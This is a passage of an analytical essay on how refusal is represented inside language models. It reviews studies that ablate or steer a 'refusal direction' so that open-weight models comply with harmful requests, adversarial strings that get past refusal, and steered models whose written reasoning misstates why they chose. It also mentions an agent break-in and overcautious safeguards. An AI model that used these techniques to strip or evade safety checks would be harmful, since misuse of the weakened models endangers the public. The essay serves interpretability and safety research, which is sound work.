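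There is much less evidence that the models have caused harm than that they are available. Apart from one extremist chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using them. Its benchmark measures whether a model provides what someone asked for, not whether that person could act on it. 10a Labs classified 25% of the applications it found as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

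The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that AI developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled attack as a credible concern. A small chance of a very large harm can outweigh other considerations, even before any attack has happened. But estimating that chance requires judgement about rare events, and reasonable people can reach very different estimates.

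A full calculation would also subtract benefits. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The company turned to open-weight models after the safeguards on closed ones misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack. Those safeguards didn't account for the fact that the user was the victim. Poor grounding is therefore a practical problem in itself, because it gives people with legitimate purposes a reason to want a model without safeguards.

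### Where users have no access to the weights

The case is much weaker for closed models, because their users cannot access the activations or parameters. The Irish Times gives this as the reason people cannot easily apply the technique to Claude or ChatGPT.

The developer of a closed model can also update, restrict or withdraw it, and can see who is using it and for what (Hadley, 2026, *Guardrails Under Test*). According to CBS News, Anthropic banned and reported accounts engaged in misuse after discovering that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. The developer of an open-weight model has no comparable way to see what people do with their own copies.

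A developer who keeps control of a model can also combine safeguards. Arditi and colleagues tested their altered models on 159 harmful requests, with and without the standing instructions that each developer supplies. The altered Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of the requests with Meta's instructions, which tell the model to avoid harmful content, and to 79.9% without them. So written instructions could still reduce harmful answers from a model that had lost its refusal direction. The effect varied by model, and Qwen 7B complied about three-quarters of the time either way. Someone who runs an open-weight model can leave the instructions out, but a user of a closed model can't.

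The top row of the table applies to closed models. The attacker has to get past working refusal through prompts, and the chance of success depends on what the refusal responds to. Grounding is therefore a central question for a closed model, by the same reasoning that makes it almost irrelevant for an open-weight one.

### What stays intact after ablation

The conceptual form of the argument uses "shallow" to mean poorly connected to the rest of what the model computes. It draws on an intuition about people. If a drug removed a man's honesty overnight and left his work, friendships and conversation unchanged, his friends might conclude that honesty had never had much to do with how he lived.

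The claim that removing refusal leaves everything else in a model intact comes from tests that Arditi and colleagues ran before and after the removal. These included MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The table gives the scores before and after removal for the largest model in each family, and for Qwen 7B, which had the largest drop on any test.

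| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama-2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 56.8 → 54.8 | 48.1 → 41.8 | 51.6 → 47.9 |

Excluding TruthfulQA, scores fell by less than 1% on average, and most changes were too small to distinguish from noise. The exceptions were Qwen 7B, which scored lower on MMLU and GSM8K, and Yi 34B, which scored lower on MMLU and on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The models also predicted ordinary web text about as well as before, with their average error rising by at most 1.4%.

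TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all 13 would fall about once in 8,000 times, so chance is a poor explanation. Arditi and colleagues suggest that the test comes close to subjects that models refuse, since it includes questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. They asked Llama-3 8B why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original model replied that the government does not lie about this, while the altered one offered reasons for a cover-up, such as fear of public panic. Yet an altered Llama-3 70B, asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, still said there is none.

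Removing refusal thus seems to weaken a model's habit of challenging false premises without eliminating it. This counts somewhat against the conceptual form, because it suggests that refusal was connected to a wider tendency to resist users' requests. The connection may not be deep, though, because a direction computed as a difference of averages can capture more than refusal, and ablating it may have accidentally damaged a separate habit.

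Even if removing refusal left the model's abilities perfectly intact, that would not show whether refusal depends on what the model knows. To find out, researchers would have to alter that knowledge and check whether the refusals change.

People can also reverse decisions outside AI without disturbing anything else. A bank's credit committee may spend a week on a loan application and then record the outcome in one database field. If someone changes "declined" to "approved", the bank pays out and its other departments carry on as usual. This doesn't show that the committee failed to read the applicant's accounts, because changing the last step of any decision leaves the earlier steps intact, whether they were careful or careless. The bank should still worry about who can edit the database, and a more careful committee would not solve that problem.

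### Depth as inability

In his online comment, Arditi likened refusal to a classifier in front of an intact ability. He contrasted this with unlearning, which tries to damage the ability itself so that getting past the classifier gains the user nothing. He called refusal shallow and unlearning deep, but added that this was his own way of thinking about the terms and may not match other people's.

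The distinction is useful for safety because it identifies what an attacker gains by defeating refusal, but it does not measure how good the decision to refuse is. A locksmith who declines to open a stranger's front door still knows how to open it, however carefully she made the decision. If the locksmith lost the skill, the stranger would be safer, but she would no longer be making a choice. Every choice between acting and declining is shallow in Arditi's sense, because declining requires the ability to act.

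Arditi made the comment in a discussion of *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post about one unlearning method. So even unlearning, his example of depth, may not always be deep, because an ability that seems to be gone may only have become harder to reach.

### A semantic decision or a linear feature

In *The Geometry of Refusal*, Ratnakar and Vats (2026) ask whether refusal is "a deep semantic decision or a manipulable linear feature". After steering seven open-weight models, they conclude that it is a linear feature and that safety training in models such as Llama acts as a "wrapper" around abilities it leaves unchanged.

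In the imaginary model, refusal was easy to remove even though it depended on who owned the phone to be tracked, so they were wrong to assume in their question that refusal cannot be both.

Ratnakar and Vats also report that Llama-3.1 processes harmful and harmless requests almost identically through 95% of its layers, while Qwen-2.5 separates them about 40% of the way through. They infer that refusal in Qwen is more entangled with its reasoning. In one test, even their strongest steering made Qwen-2.5-7B comply with only 68.5% of harmful requests, against more than 96% for the Llama models. But on a different set of requests, weaker steering produced 90% compliance from Qwen and 95% from Llama-3.1, so much of the difference may come from the choice of requests.

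The claim about Llama is also hard to reconcile with the 2024 experiment, in which Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction of the closely related Llama-3 8B just over a third of the way through its layers. One possible explanation is that a difference along one direction among thousands barely changes a measure of the whole activation, even though it determines whether the model refuses.

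Ratnakar and Vats intervene at the model's output and regard success there as direct evidence that safety is encoded at the surface. But intervening at the output can reverse any choice between words, so success is weak evidence about how much computation came before the choice.

They hope that future training will entangle safety with general ability, so that refusal becomes a deep semantic property that nobody can easily remove. Entanglement would make an open-weight model safer, because refusal would be harder to remove, but it would not make refusal any more semantic. Developers could entangle a crude rule, such as refusing every request that contains the word "kill", with a model's grammar so thoroughly that removing the rule would ruin the model's sentences. The rule would be very hard to remove, but the model would still refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a frozen process.

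## How much of the finding the argument predicts

The claim that refusal passes through a single direction could mean that the direction separates only the prompts researchers used to find it, or that it also predicts the model's choice on new prompts. It could also mean that intervening on the direction changes the choice on one prompt, or on nearly all of them. The argument that any yes-or-no decision would pass through a single direction explains some of these results much better than others.

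### Sorting the prompts that defined the direction

Arditi and colleagues computed each model's candidate directions from 256 prompts. In Llama-3 8B, one of their 13 models, an activation contains 4,096 numbers. With so few points in so many dimensions, some direction will separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones no matter what the activations represent.

The same thing happens with dots on a sheet of paper. If three dots don't lie on one line, a straight line can separate the red ones from the blue ones however they are coloured. With four dots this can fail, for example when two opposite corners of a square are red and the other two are blue. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many colourings a flat boundary can separate, for any number of points and dimensions. His result applies to points in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no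 four on a plane and so on. If there is at most one more point than there are dimensions, a boundary exists for every colouring. In 4,096 dimensions that allows 4,097 points, and with 8,194 points a boundary still exists for half of all colourings.

A direction with a cut-off is a boundary of this kind, since it puts activations with projections above the cut-off on one side and the rest on the other. A researcher could therefore label each of the 256 prompts "harmful" or "harmless" by coin toss and still find a direction that separates the two groups perfectly.

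Arditi and colleagues subtracted averages instead of searching for the best boundary, which makes a chance separation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Each prompt makes up 1/128 of its own group's average, so it tends to pull the direction towards separating it correctly. Suppose the 4,096 numbers in each activation varied independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. With random labels, the activations' dot products with the difference of averages would centre on +32 for one group and −32 for the other, with a standard deviation of about 8. New prompts would centre on zero whatever their label. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the effect would be weaker, but it is still a good reason to ignore how well a direction separates the prompts used to compute it.

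Testing on new prompts is the basic remedy, and the 2024 experiment did this. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a stricter one for probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property such as part of speech from a model's activations. They trained the same probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can succeed at this only by memorising words. If it does nearly as well on the control task as on the real one, its success on the real one is weak evidence about what the model represents.

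A control task for refusal could randomly label the verbs that open requests, for example "write" and "list" as harmful and "explain" and "describe" as harmless. If a direction fitted to these labels sorted new prompts as well as the refusal direction does, accuracy on new prompts would be weak evidence that the model itself uses the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

### Reading the choice near the output

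Near the output, the argument also predicts success on new prompts. The difference between the stored lists for two opening words is the same for every prompt, so it gives the odds between those words on untried prompts without any fitting.

Real refusals come fairly close to this two-word case. Arditi and colleagues could estimate a model's chance of refusing from one or two opening tokens per model family. In Gemma 2B, refusals generally began with "I", and the log-odds of that token separated harmful requests from harmless ones. So finding that refusal was readable only in the last layer or two would have been unsurprising, and would have had no bearing on whether refusal was shallow in any sense.

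This guarantee doesn't cover the middle layers. Later layers can combine numbers in ways that a single projection can't, so a middle layer could contain all the information needed for the choice even if no single direction captures it.

### Steering a single prompt

A weaker guarantee does reach the middle layers, and it concerns steering. The later layers turn a middle-layer activation into log-odds of refusing through a calculation that is smooth almost everywhere. For a small shift in the activation, this gives:

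change in log-odds ≈ g · shift

Here g is the *gradient*, a list of how much the log-odds rise per unit increase in each number in the activation. If g is (0.3, −0.4), its length is 0.5, and scaling it to length one gives the direction (0.6, −0.8). Moving the activation 0.2 units along this direction raises the log-odds by about 0.1, and moving it the other way lowers them by the same amount. Such a direction exists for any prompt at any layer unless every entry in the gradient is zero.

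The formula covers only small changes to the activations, and turning a refusal into an answer may take a large one. Some large change that ends the refusal always exists, but it need not make the model answer the original request. For example, someone could shift all the activations at a layer to the values they would have for a request for a bread recipe, and the model would then give a bread recipe. The result of the 2024 experiment is more impressive because the models answered the question they had been asked.

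### Steering every prompt in the same direction

Each prompt has its own gradient, and the argument so far doesn't imply that the gradients of different prompts agree. Suppose one prompt has the gradient (1, 0) and another has (0, 1). The direction halfway between them, (0.71, 0.71), raises the log-odds of both by 0.71 per unit. This is 71% of the effect each prompt would get from its own best direction, so one direction can work for both.

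Now suppose the gradients are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Any move that makes the model more likely to refuse one prompt makes it less likely to refuse the other, so the prompts share no steering direction. Yet the model makes a clear choice on both prompts, each choice can be steered separately, and both can be read from the output. A choice between two outcomes therefore doesn't guarantee a shared direction in the middle layers.

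In a space with many dimensions, a single direction can easily have a weak effect on many prompts. If 256 prompts had gradients at right angles to one another, one direction could still raise the log-odds of refusal for every prompt, but with only a sixteenth of the effect of each prompt's own best direction. Researchers would have to push 16 times as far to get the same effect, probably well outside the range of activations that the model normally produces. The direction would have no effect on a new prompt whose gradient was at right angles to all the others. The 2024 result is surprising because one direction had a strong effect on new requests, about subjects as different as malware and disinformation.

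Ablation is a more demanding test than steering. The gradient describes how the log-odds would respond to a push along a direction, not whether the model uses that direction by itself. Steering along a direction could have a strong effect even if harmful and harmless requests both have zero projection onto it, and ablating it would then change nothing. Ablating the refusal direction did stop refusal, so the models must have been using it.

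The 2024 paper also includes a rough comparison of tailored and shared interventions. The tailored method searches for a string of text that defeats refusal on one request, and the shared one removes the refusal direction for all requests. In Qwen 7B, the tailored method succeeded on 79.5% of requests and the shared one on 79.2%. In Llama-2 70B, with its standing instructions in place, the figures were 36.0% and 4.4%. The gap has several possible causes, because one method changes the text and the other changes the model. Still, being able to change a model's choice on each request separately doesn't ensure that one intervention will change it on all of them.

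### How early the direction works

Most of the refusal directions came from around the middle of the network. The output arithmetic would still explain them if they had come from near the end. Arditi and colleagues found the earliest 26% of the way through the layers, in Llama-2 70B, and the latest 78% through, in Qwen 72B. The median was 56%, and both Llama-3 models were below 40%.

Two of these cases are weaker than the rest. The search excluded the last fifth of the layers, and the direction for Qwen 72B came from one layer short of that limit, so a later layer might have given a better one. In Llama-3 70B, adding the direction raised the average log-odds of refusing harmless requests to only 0.13, barely above even odds, compared with 7.7 in Llama-3 8B.

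The group took each direction from a single layer but ablated it at every layer, including the last few. A direction from a middle layer could therefore in principle have worked by interfering with the choice of the response's opening words in the last layers.

Two further results make this unlikely. Arditi and colleagues also subtracted the direction at only the layer it came from, which in Llama-3 8B is just over a third of the way through. Refusal of harmful requests fell from 95% to 1%, the same as with ablation. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* limited ablation to the middle third of the layers in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Ablating one direction was still enough to suppress refusal of harmful requests, even when the model was explicitly told to decline them.

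In at least some models, one direction in the middle of the network controls refusal across many kinds of harmful request. Neither the output arithmetic nor the gradient predicts this.

### Models in which one direction is not enough

If the argument did predict a shared direction, it would predict one in every model that refuses, since all of them must choose between refusing and complying. The evidence from models outside the original 13 is mixed.

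Leung's small reproduction matched the 2024 result. Leung had first tried a different model, Gemma 3 1B, but it refused only about 40% of harmful prompts to begin with. That was below the minimum Leung had set in advance for a fair test, so the Gemma attempt is not a counterexample.

An informal replication on seven small models found more variation. With one direction ablated, four of the models, including Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, complied with about 80% to 96% of harmful prompts. Phi-3-mini complied with about 39%, and the 1B and 3B versions of Llama-3.2 complied with no more than 21%. On a second, larger set of prompts, both of these Llamas complied with about 25%, and combining directions from three layers raised this to between 34% and 37%. These results are only suggestive, because another language model scored the responses and a better way of choosing the direction might have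 given higher numbers.

Winninger (2026) reports a more systematic comparison in a workshop paper, *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*. Winninger looks for a *subspace*, meaning several directions and all their mixtures, and checks how much more refusal disappears when more of them are ablated. The method fits a flexible classifier that tells harmful requests from harmless ones, then finds the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest. The table shows how often each model gave harmful information in reply to harmful requests after ablating the ordinary difference of averages, or one, three or five of Winninger's directions.

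| Model | Unaltered | Difference of averages | One direction | Three directions | Five directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% | 65% | 77% | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 80% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 51% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 7% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Ablating one direction removed most refusal in Qwen2.5 7B and the smallest Qwen3 model, but very little in the two largest Qwen3 models. Winninger tried four ways of finding a direction in Qwen3 8B, and no single direction raised compliance above 23%. Ablating up to ten random directions made no difference to refusal in the 8B and 14B models, so general disruption can't explain why ablating more directions worked better in those models. But in the 1.7B model, ablating random directions raised compliance from 22% to 45%, so disruption may account for part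 of the 80% compliance reported for that model.

The larger models may still have a single direction that these methods missed. Winninger chose layers by how well the classifier separated the two kinds of request, but the layer where they are easiest to separate may not be the one where refusal is easiest to change. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* found a working refusal direction in Qwen3-8B. Winninger also warns that changing the judge's instructions can change the scores. The Qwen3 models reason at length before they answer, so a direction taken from the end of the request may miss part of the decision whether to refuse.

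Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the largest models resisted single-direction ablation in Winninger's tests and two of the smallest resisted it in the informal replication. Whether ablating one direction is enough seems to depend on how the model was built and trained, and the argument from two outcomes doesn't account for that.

### Cones and independent directions

Even where one direction is enough, it may not be the only one. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) started from a random direction, instead of subtracting averages, and adjusted it until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and ablating it made the model answer harmful ones. They also penalised any change in the model's replies to harmless requests when the direction was ablated.

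This produced directions that removed refusal about as well as the difference of averages, with less damage elsewhere. On TruthfulQA, the test on which all 13 original models lost points, the loss was 40% smaller on average. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, the score fell from 61.1 to 56.7, compared with 52.8 using the difference of averages. Some of the damage seen in 2024 therefore came from how the group computed the direction, not from the loss of refusal.

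Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for *cones*, each containing every mixture of several perpendicular directions in positive amounts. They found cones of up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. They sampled 256 directions from each cone and measured how well ablating each direction removed refusal. As the number of dimensions rose, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, especially in smaller models. For Gemma 2 2B, the directions' performance dropped sharply beyond four dimensions.

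They conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. If they are right, this would undercut the claim that everything relevant to refusal is combined into one signal, but a cone is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than it appears.

Suppose a model has two numbers per activation, x and y, and its log-odds of refusing are x + y − 5. A harmful request with the activation (4, 4) has log-odds of 3, so the model refuses it with a probability of 95%. Ablating the x direction changes the activation to (0, 4) and the log-odds to −1, so the model will probably comply. Ablating the y direction has the same effect. These two directions are at right angles, and ablating any positive mixture of them also makes the model likely to comply. The direction (0.71, 0.71) works best, since ablating it takes the log-odds to −5. Yet the model has only one decision rule, which adds two numbers and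 compares the total with 5.

Wollschläger and colleagues found that two perpendicular directions can still be connected, since ablating one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore set a stricter test, *representational independence*, which two directions pass if ablating either one leaves the other's strength unchanged throughout the network. Several directions passed and still removed refusal when ablated, though each new one was less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together removed more refusal, and ablating four or more removed more than ablating the difference of averages.

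The model also responds to at least one of these directions in ordinary use. The researchers found strings of text that made that direction much weaker when added to harmful requests, and 36% of these attempts got past the model's refusal.

These are good reasons to think refusal has several independent inputs, but weaker reasons to think the model makes several independent decisions. In the two-number example, x and y are also independent, ablating both works better than ablating either, and text that lowered x would get past refusal, even though both feed into one sum. The researchers also trained all their directions towards the same target replies, which they had produced with the original refusal direction. They acknowledge that this may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

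The cones change little about what the argument predicts. Most of the directions in a good cone work across many prompts, so prompts do share directions, and that still needs an explanation. But the cones weaken the case for treating the difference of averages as the one place where the model stores its decision.

### If the decision comes early

The argument fully explains why the choice to refuse is readable near the output. It explains at most part of why one direction in the middle layers of many models steers the response to nearly all harmful requests.

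A defender can reply that if a model determines whether to refuse by 40% of the way through its layers, the activations between that point and the output must contain some record of the decision, because the output depends on it. If the record takes the same form for every request, changing it will change the outcome for every request. The gradients for different prompts will then point in similar directions, because they all pass through the same record.

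This reply is correct but incomplete. It would explain why the direction works on requests about such different subjects, but it assumes that the model decides early and records the decision in one common form. Both are facts about particular models that researchers had to discover. A model could assess fraud and malware separately until the last few layers, or record its decisions in several forms. Qwen3 14B also has to carry its decision forward, yet none of the methods Winninger tried found a single direction, or a set of five, that would remove most of its refusals.

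Refusal under instruction is another difficult case for the argument. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* tests models told to decline every request, including harmless ones such as comparing nuclear fission with fusion. The decision to refuse is about as early and simple as it could be, since the instruction settles it before the model has processed the question. Yet ablating up to five directions had little effect in Llama-3.1-8B, and in Qwen2.5-3B it reduced refusal only when it also made the replies incoherent. Ablating the direction for safety refusal didn't reduce these refusals much either. However, the researchers took the directions for this kind of refusal from the end of finished replies, long after the decision. A defender of the argument can answer that a direction taken from just before the reply might have worked better.

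The record in the middle layers may also not be a decision. Arditi and colleagues took the refusal directions of four chat models and looked for them in the corresponding base models. Harmful requests already had much higher projections onto these directions than harmless ones. Safety training therefore seems to have connected refusal to a distinction that the base model had already learned, perhaps something like harmfulness. In that case, the direction existed before the model had to choose between answering and declining, so the need to choose can't have created it. That need could still help explain why training made refusal depend so heavily on the direction.

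## Whether other choices have the same structure

If having to choose between acting and declining is enough to produce a single direction, choices unrelated to safety should produce one too. Researchers have looked for directions behind several such choices. Some involve refusing for reasons other than safety, and others involve something else, such as whether to look up an answer.

### Other reasons for declining

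Joad and colleagues compared 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four are unrelated to safety: requests that leave out something essential, questions with no definite answer, requests for abilities the model lacks, and questions that treat the model as a person. The last category covers harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses because they sound dangerous. For each category, the researchers subtracted the average activation on 32 harmless requests from the average on 32 requests in the category.

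The researchers compared the resulting directions by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Typical pairs in Gemma scored between 0.4 and 0.6, or angles of 53 to 66 degrees. Hate speech and help with crimes had nearly the same direction (0.92), while incomplete requests and wrongly refused ones were almost at right angles (−0.06). When the researchers recalculated a single category's direction from different prompts, the versions had an average similarity of at least 0.97, so random variation in the prompts doesn't explain the differences between categories.

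Yet adding any of these directions had much the same effect. The test used 200 requests, half of which the model already refused. In Gemma, each of the 11 directions raised refusal to at least 92% for both harmful and harmless requests. Most had nearly as strong an effect in the other two models. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which raised refusal of harmful requests to only 65% in Llama and left it at 50% in Qwen.

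The directions look more alike in these figures than they are, because once a model refuses nearly everything, no direction can raise refusal much further. At moderate strengths, the safety directions raised refusal faster than the others.

The directions differed more in the reasons the model gave for refusing. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along the direction for unsupported abilities, all its refusals of harmful requests cited its own limits. Its stated reason for not helping to steal money from an old lady was that it had no body. With the direction for help with crimes, 88% of its refusals cited safety or ethics. The reasons matched the directions less closely in Llama, where safety was the most common reason (48%) even with the direction for questions that treat the model as human.

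The topics of the prompts might have caused this difference in style. To check, the researchers rewrote harmful prompts to invite the model to plead inability while keeping the same topics, then recalculated the direction. Steering Gemma along the new direction raised the number of refusals that cited inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Of five similar rewrites, three had smaller effects and two had none.

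### Adding and removing give different answers

Ablation separated the categories more clearly. Joad and colleagues ablated one direction derived from safety refusals and retested each category on 47 prompts that Gemma had refused. Gemma no longer refused any requests for hate speech or help with crimes, but still refused 34% to 45% of the requests in each of the four non-safety categories. Llama and Qwen refused 11% to 49% of the same prompts in each of these categories. Those two models may not have refused all the prompts before ablation, because the researchers had chosen prompts that Gemma refused.

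One explanation is that these models have several routes to refusal, any one of which could make them refuse. Disabling one route wouldn't prevent refusal while another still worked.

The size of the gap depends on the model. In a further test on prompts that each model had refused, a safety direction removed 96% of Gemma's safety and policy refusals but only 25% of its refusals in the four other categories. For Qwen 7B the figures were 92% and 76%, so a single direction accounts for most of that model's refusals of both kinds.

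The result of an ablation also depends on the prompts used to estimate the direction. The direction that worked well in Gemma came from 32 harmful prompts selected from a general safety dataset, and ablating it removed 76% of refusals overall. Ablating another direction, estimated from a different 32 harmful prompts in the same dataset, removed 2%. A failed ablation can therefore mean that the researchers had a poor estimate of the direction.

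For the same reason, the evidence for a shared component is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. According to the summary, a direction drawn from all 11 categories removed 70% to 87% of refusals. In the detailed results, directions drawn from all 11 categories removed 27% to 46% on average, and the higher figures came from directions built in other ways.

### Refusing from ignorance

The categories in that study differ in topic as well as in the reason for declining. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed much of the difference in topic by writing 213 sets of four closely matched questions. In each set, one question has no answer the model could know, perhaps because it asks about someone who doesn't exist. Another has a similar form but asks for something sensitive, such as a real person's private details.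 The other two are altered versions that the model can properly answer. The researchers tested three chat models and a further-trained version of each, and kept only the sets on which all six models declined and answered as intended.

The directions for ignorance and safety were most alike between a quarter and halfway through the layers, where their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79. This is higher than for most pairs in the 11-category study, possibly because the questions were better matched. The paper also cites each direction's projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the direction halfway between them as a sign that the shared part dominates. But those projections follow geometrically from the cosine similarity, and even two directions at right angles would each have a projection of 0.71.

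A better test is to train a classifier on one kind of refusal and try it on the other. Son and colleagues found that classifiers trained to tell safety refusals from their harmless counterparts were 80% to 86% accurate on refusals from ignorance. Classifiers trained on refusals from ignorance were only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. If both choices depended on the same number, each classifier should have worked on both. The ignorance classifiers may have relied partly on signs that a name was unfamiliar, which don't help when the person is real.

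The researchers conclude that a model first selects refusal and later selects the grounds for it. As this account predicts, differences in the projection onto an ignorance-specific direction appeared mainly in the last layers. But the gap between the classifiers was present from the early layers, so the model must encode some information about the grounds well before the last layers.

Both choices could be steered. Adding either direction at the layer where the two directions were most similar made the further-trained Llama refuse many questions it had previously answered. The effect was moderate in Qwen and smaller in Gemma.

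Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, also found directions in Gemma 2 that track whether the model recognises a name, with the most general ones in the middle layers. Steering along these directions could make the model decline questions about people it knew, or invent facts about people it didn't. The model's choice of whether to answer seems to depend on something relevant, its own knowledge, although recognising a name is only a rough guide to knowing the answer.

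### Refusing to disclose instructions

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals to reveal the model's own instructions. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for the two kinds of refusal were about 75 degrees apart at layer 20 of 42. They then disabled 250 internal features associated with each kind of request. Disabling the features for harmful requests cut refusal of those requests from 100% to 55% and left refusal to reveal instructions at 100%. Disabling the features for requests to reveal instructions cut refusal of those requests from 100% to 35%, while refusal of harmful requests was still 95%.

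The 35% overstates how much changed, so it is weaker evidence for two separate switches than it seems. It came from a program that looked for refusal phrases. A second model, which judged whether the answers actually complied, found little change, because most of the lost refusals had become polite evasions. Most of the tests also used only 10 to 20 prompts per category.

The same study shows that steering can change the wording of a refusal without changing the choice. Khindkar and Povarova added the harmful-request direction while Gemma responded to questions about its instructions. Gemma still refused more than 80% of the time, but its use of terms such as "dangerous" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. A random direction of the same size left these terms at about 1 to 2 per 100 tokens. The reverse intervention had a much weaker effect.

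### Whether to use a tool

Many models can either call a tool, such as a web search or a calculator, or answer directly. This choice is closer to a neutral test of the argument, since neither outcome is a refusal and safety training has little to do with it.

Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, ranked questions by how likely a model was to start its reply with a tool call. They computed a direction by subtracting the average activation for the least likely questions from the average for the most likely ones. In five models, which normally called a tool on 7% to 83% of questions, subtracting twice this direction reduced calls to zero. Adding twice the direction raised the rate to 100% in four models and 82% in Qwen3-4B. In Qwen3-4B, steering worked best at layers 21 to 24. It had almost no effect below layer 7 and became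 erratic near the output.

The direction also worked for six tools that the researchers had not used to find it, including translation and weather forecasts. It had little effect on which tool Qwen3-4B picked, and the model still sent nearly all arithmetic to the calculator. Refusal is similar, in that one number affects whether the model acts and other information affects how. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) finds that the choice of tool can also be read and steered, so directions can control choices with more than two outcomes.

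Ablation, however, made tool calls more frequent, whereas it makes refusal less frequent. Setting the projection to zero raised the rate of tool calls from 5% to 11% in Qwen3-4B and from 37% to 90% in Gemma-4-E4B. The average projection was well below zero in both models, so ablation pushed most questions towards calling a tool. When Chen and colleagues instead set the projection to two standard deviations below its average, both models called tools only 1% of the time.

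In the 2024 experiment, harmless requests happened to have projections near zero, so a projection of zero normally went with compliance. If those projections had been strongly negative, the same ablation might have left more refusals in place, even if refusal depended just as much on a single direction. How easily ablation removes a behaviour therefore depends partly on where zero falls in the model's normal range of projections.

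In Qwen3-4B, setting the projection to a fixed high value also worked less well than adding the direction. With the projection set three standard deviations above average, the model made calls on only 16% of questions. The researchers suggest that the choice also depends on other parts of the activation. Adding the direction may instead have worked better because it moved the activations further.

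We can't learn much about well-grounded choices from the tool-call direction, because Qwen3-4B's choice was poorly grounded in one important respect. The model answered only 29% of questions about obscure subjects correctly, yet it almost never searched, and its initial tendency to search barely varied with how well known the subject was. When Chen and colleagues steered it towards using tools, the additional searches fell mostly on obscure subjects, and accuracy on those questions rose to 56%. The model must have had information about how well known a subject was, even though that information had little effect on its unsteered choice. A choice can therefore become more sensitive to relevant facts while someone is controlling it through a single direction.

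### Choices read before the reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they act, but whether they will call a tool can often be predicted before they write a word. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict tool calls from one direction in the activations. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a random case with a tool call gets a higher reading than a random case without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. At layer 20 of Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, the score was above 0.90 on both sets of test questions, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and question set.

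The reading taken before the reasoning matched the one taken at the end more than 80% of the time, so the reasoning could still have changed a fair number of choices. An early reading may also predict a choice that the model hasn't made yet. If someone asks about the weather and a weather tool is available, even a bystander can predict that the model will call it.

To test whether the early signal affects the choice, the researchers steered the model by adding or subtracting the difference between the average activations for calling and not calling. The table shows how often this changed the model's choice at the highest strength they tried. Each figure is based on 100 questions.

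| Model and test set | Stopped calling a tool | Started calling a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

An unrelated direction of similar size changed none of the choices, so the signal has some influence. But in GLM-Z1-9B on When2Call, tripling the steering strength only raised the share of calls prevented from 10% to 11%. Steering hardly changed the choice in that case, at least in that direction, even though the choice was highly readable.

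Chen and colleagues had far more success steering the same choice in Qwen3-4B. The model's reasoning doesn't explain the gap, because Esakkiraja and colleagues found this model even harder to steer with reasoning switched off. Chen's group chose the layer where steering worked best, which may explain part of the gap. How steerable a choice appears depends on the method as well as the model.

When steering did change the choice, the model's written reasoning often justified the new one. Asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B originally explained that it couldn't. After steering, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. As with the model that called yoga dangerous, its stated reason didn't reliably show what had caused its choice.

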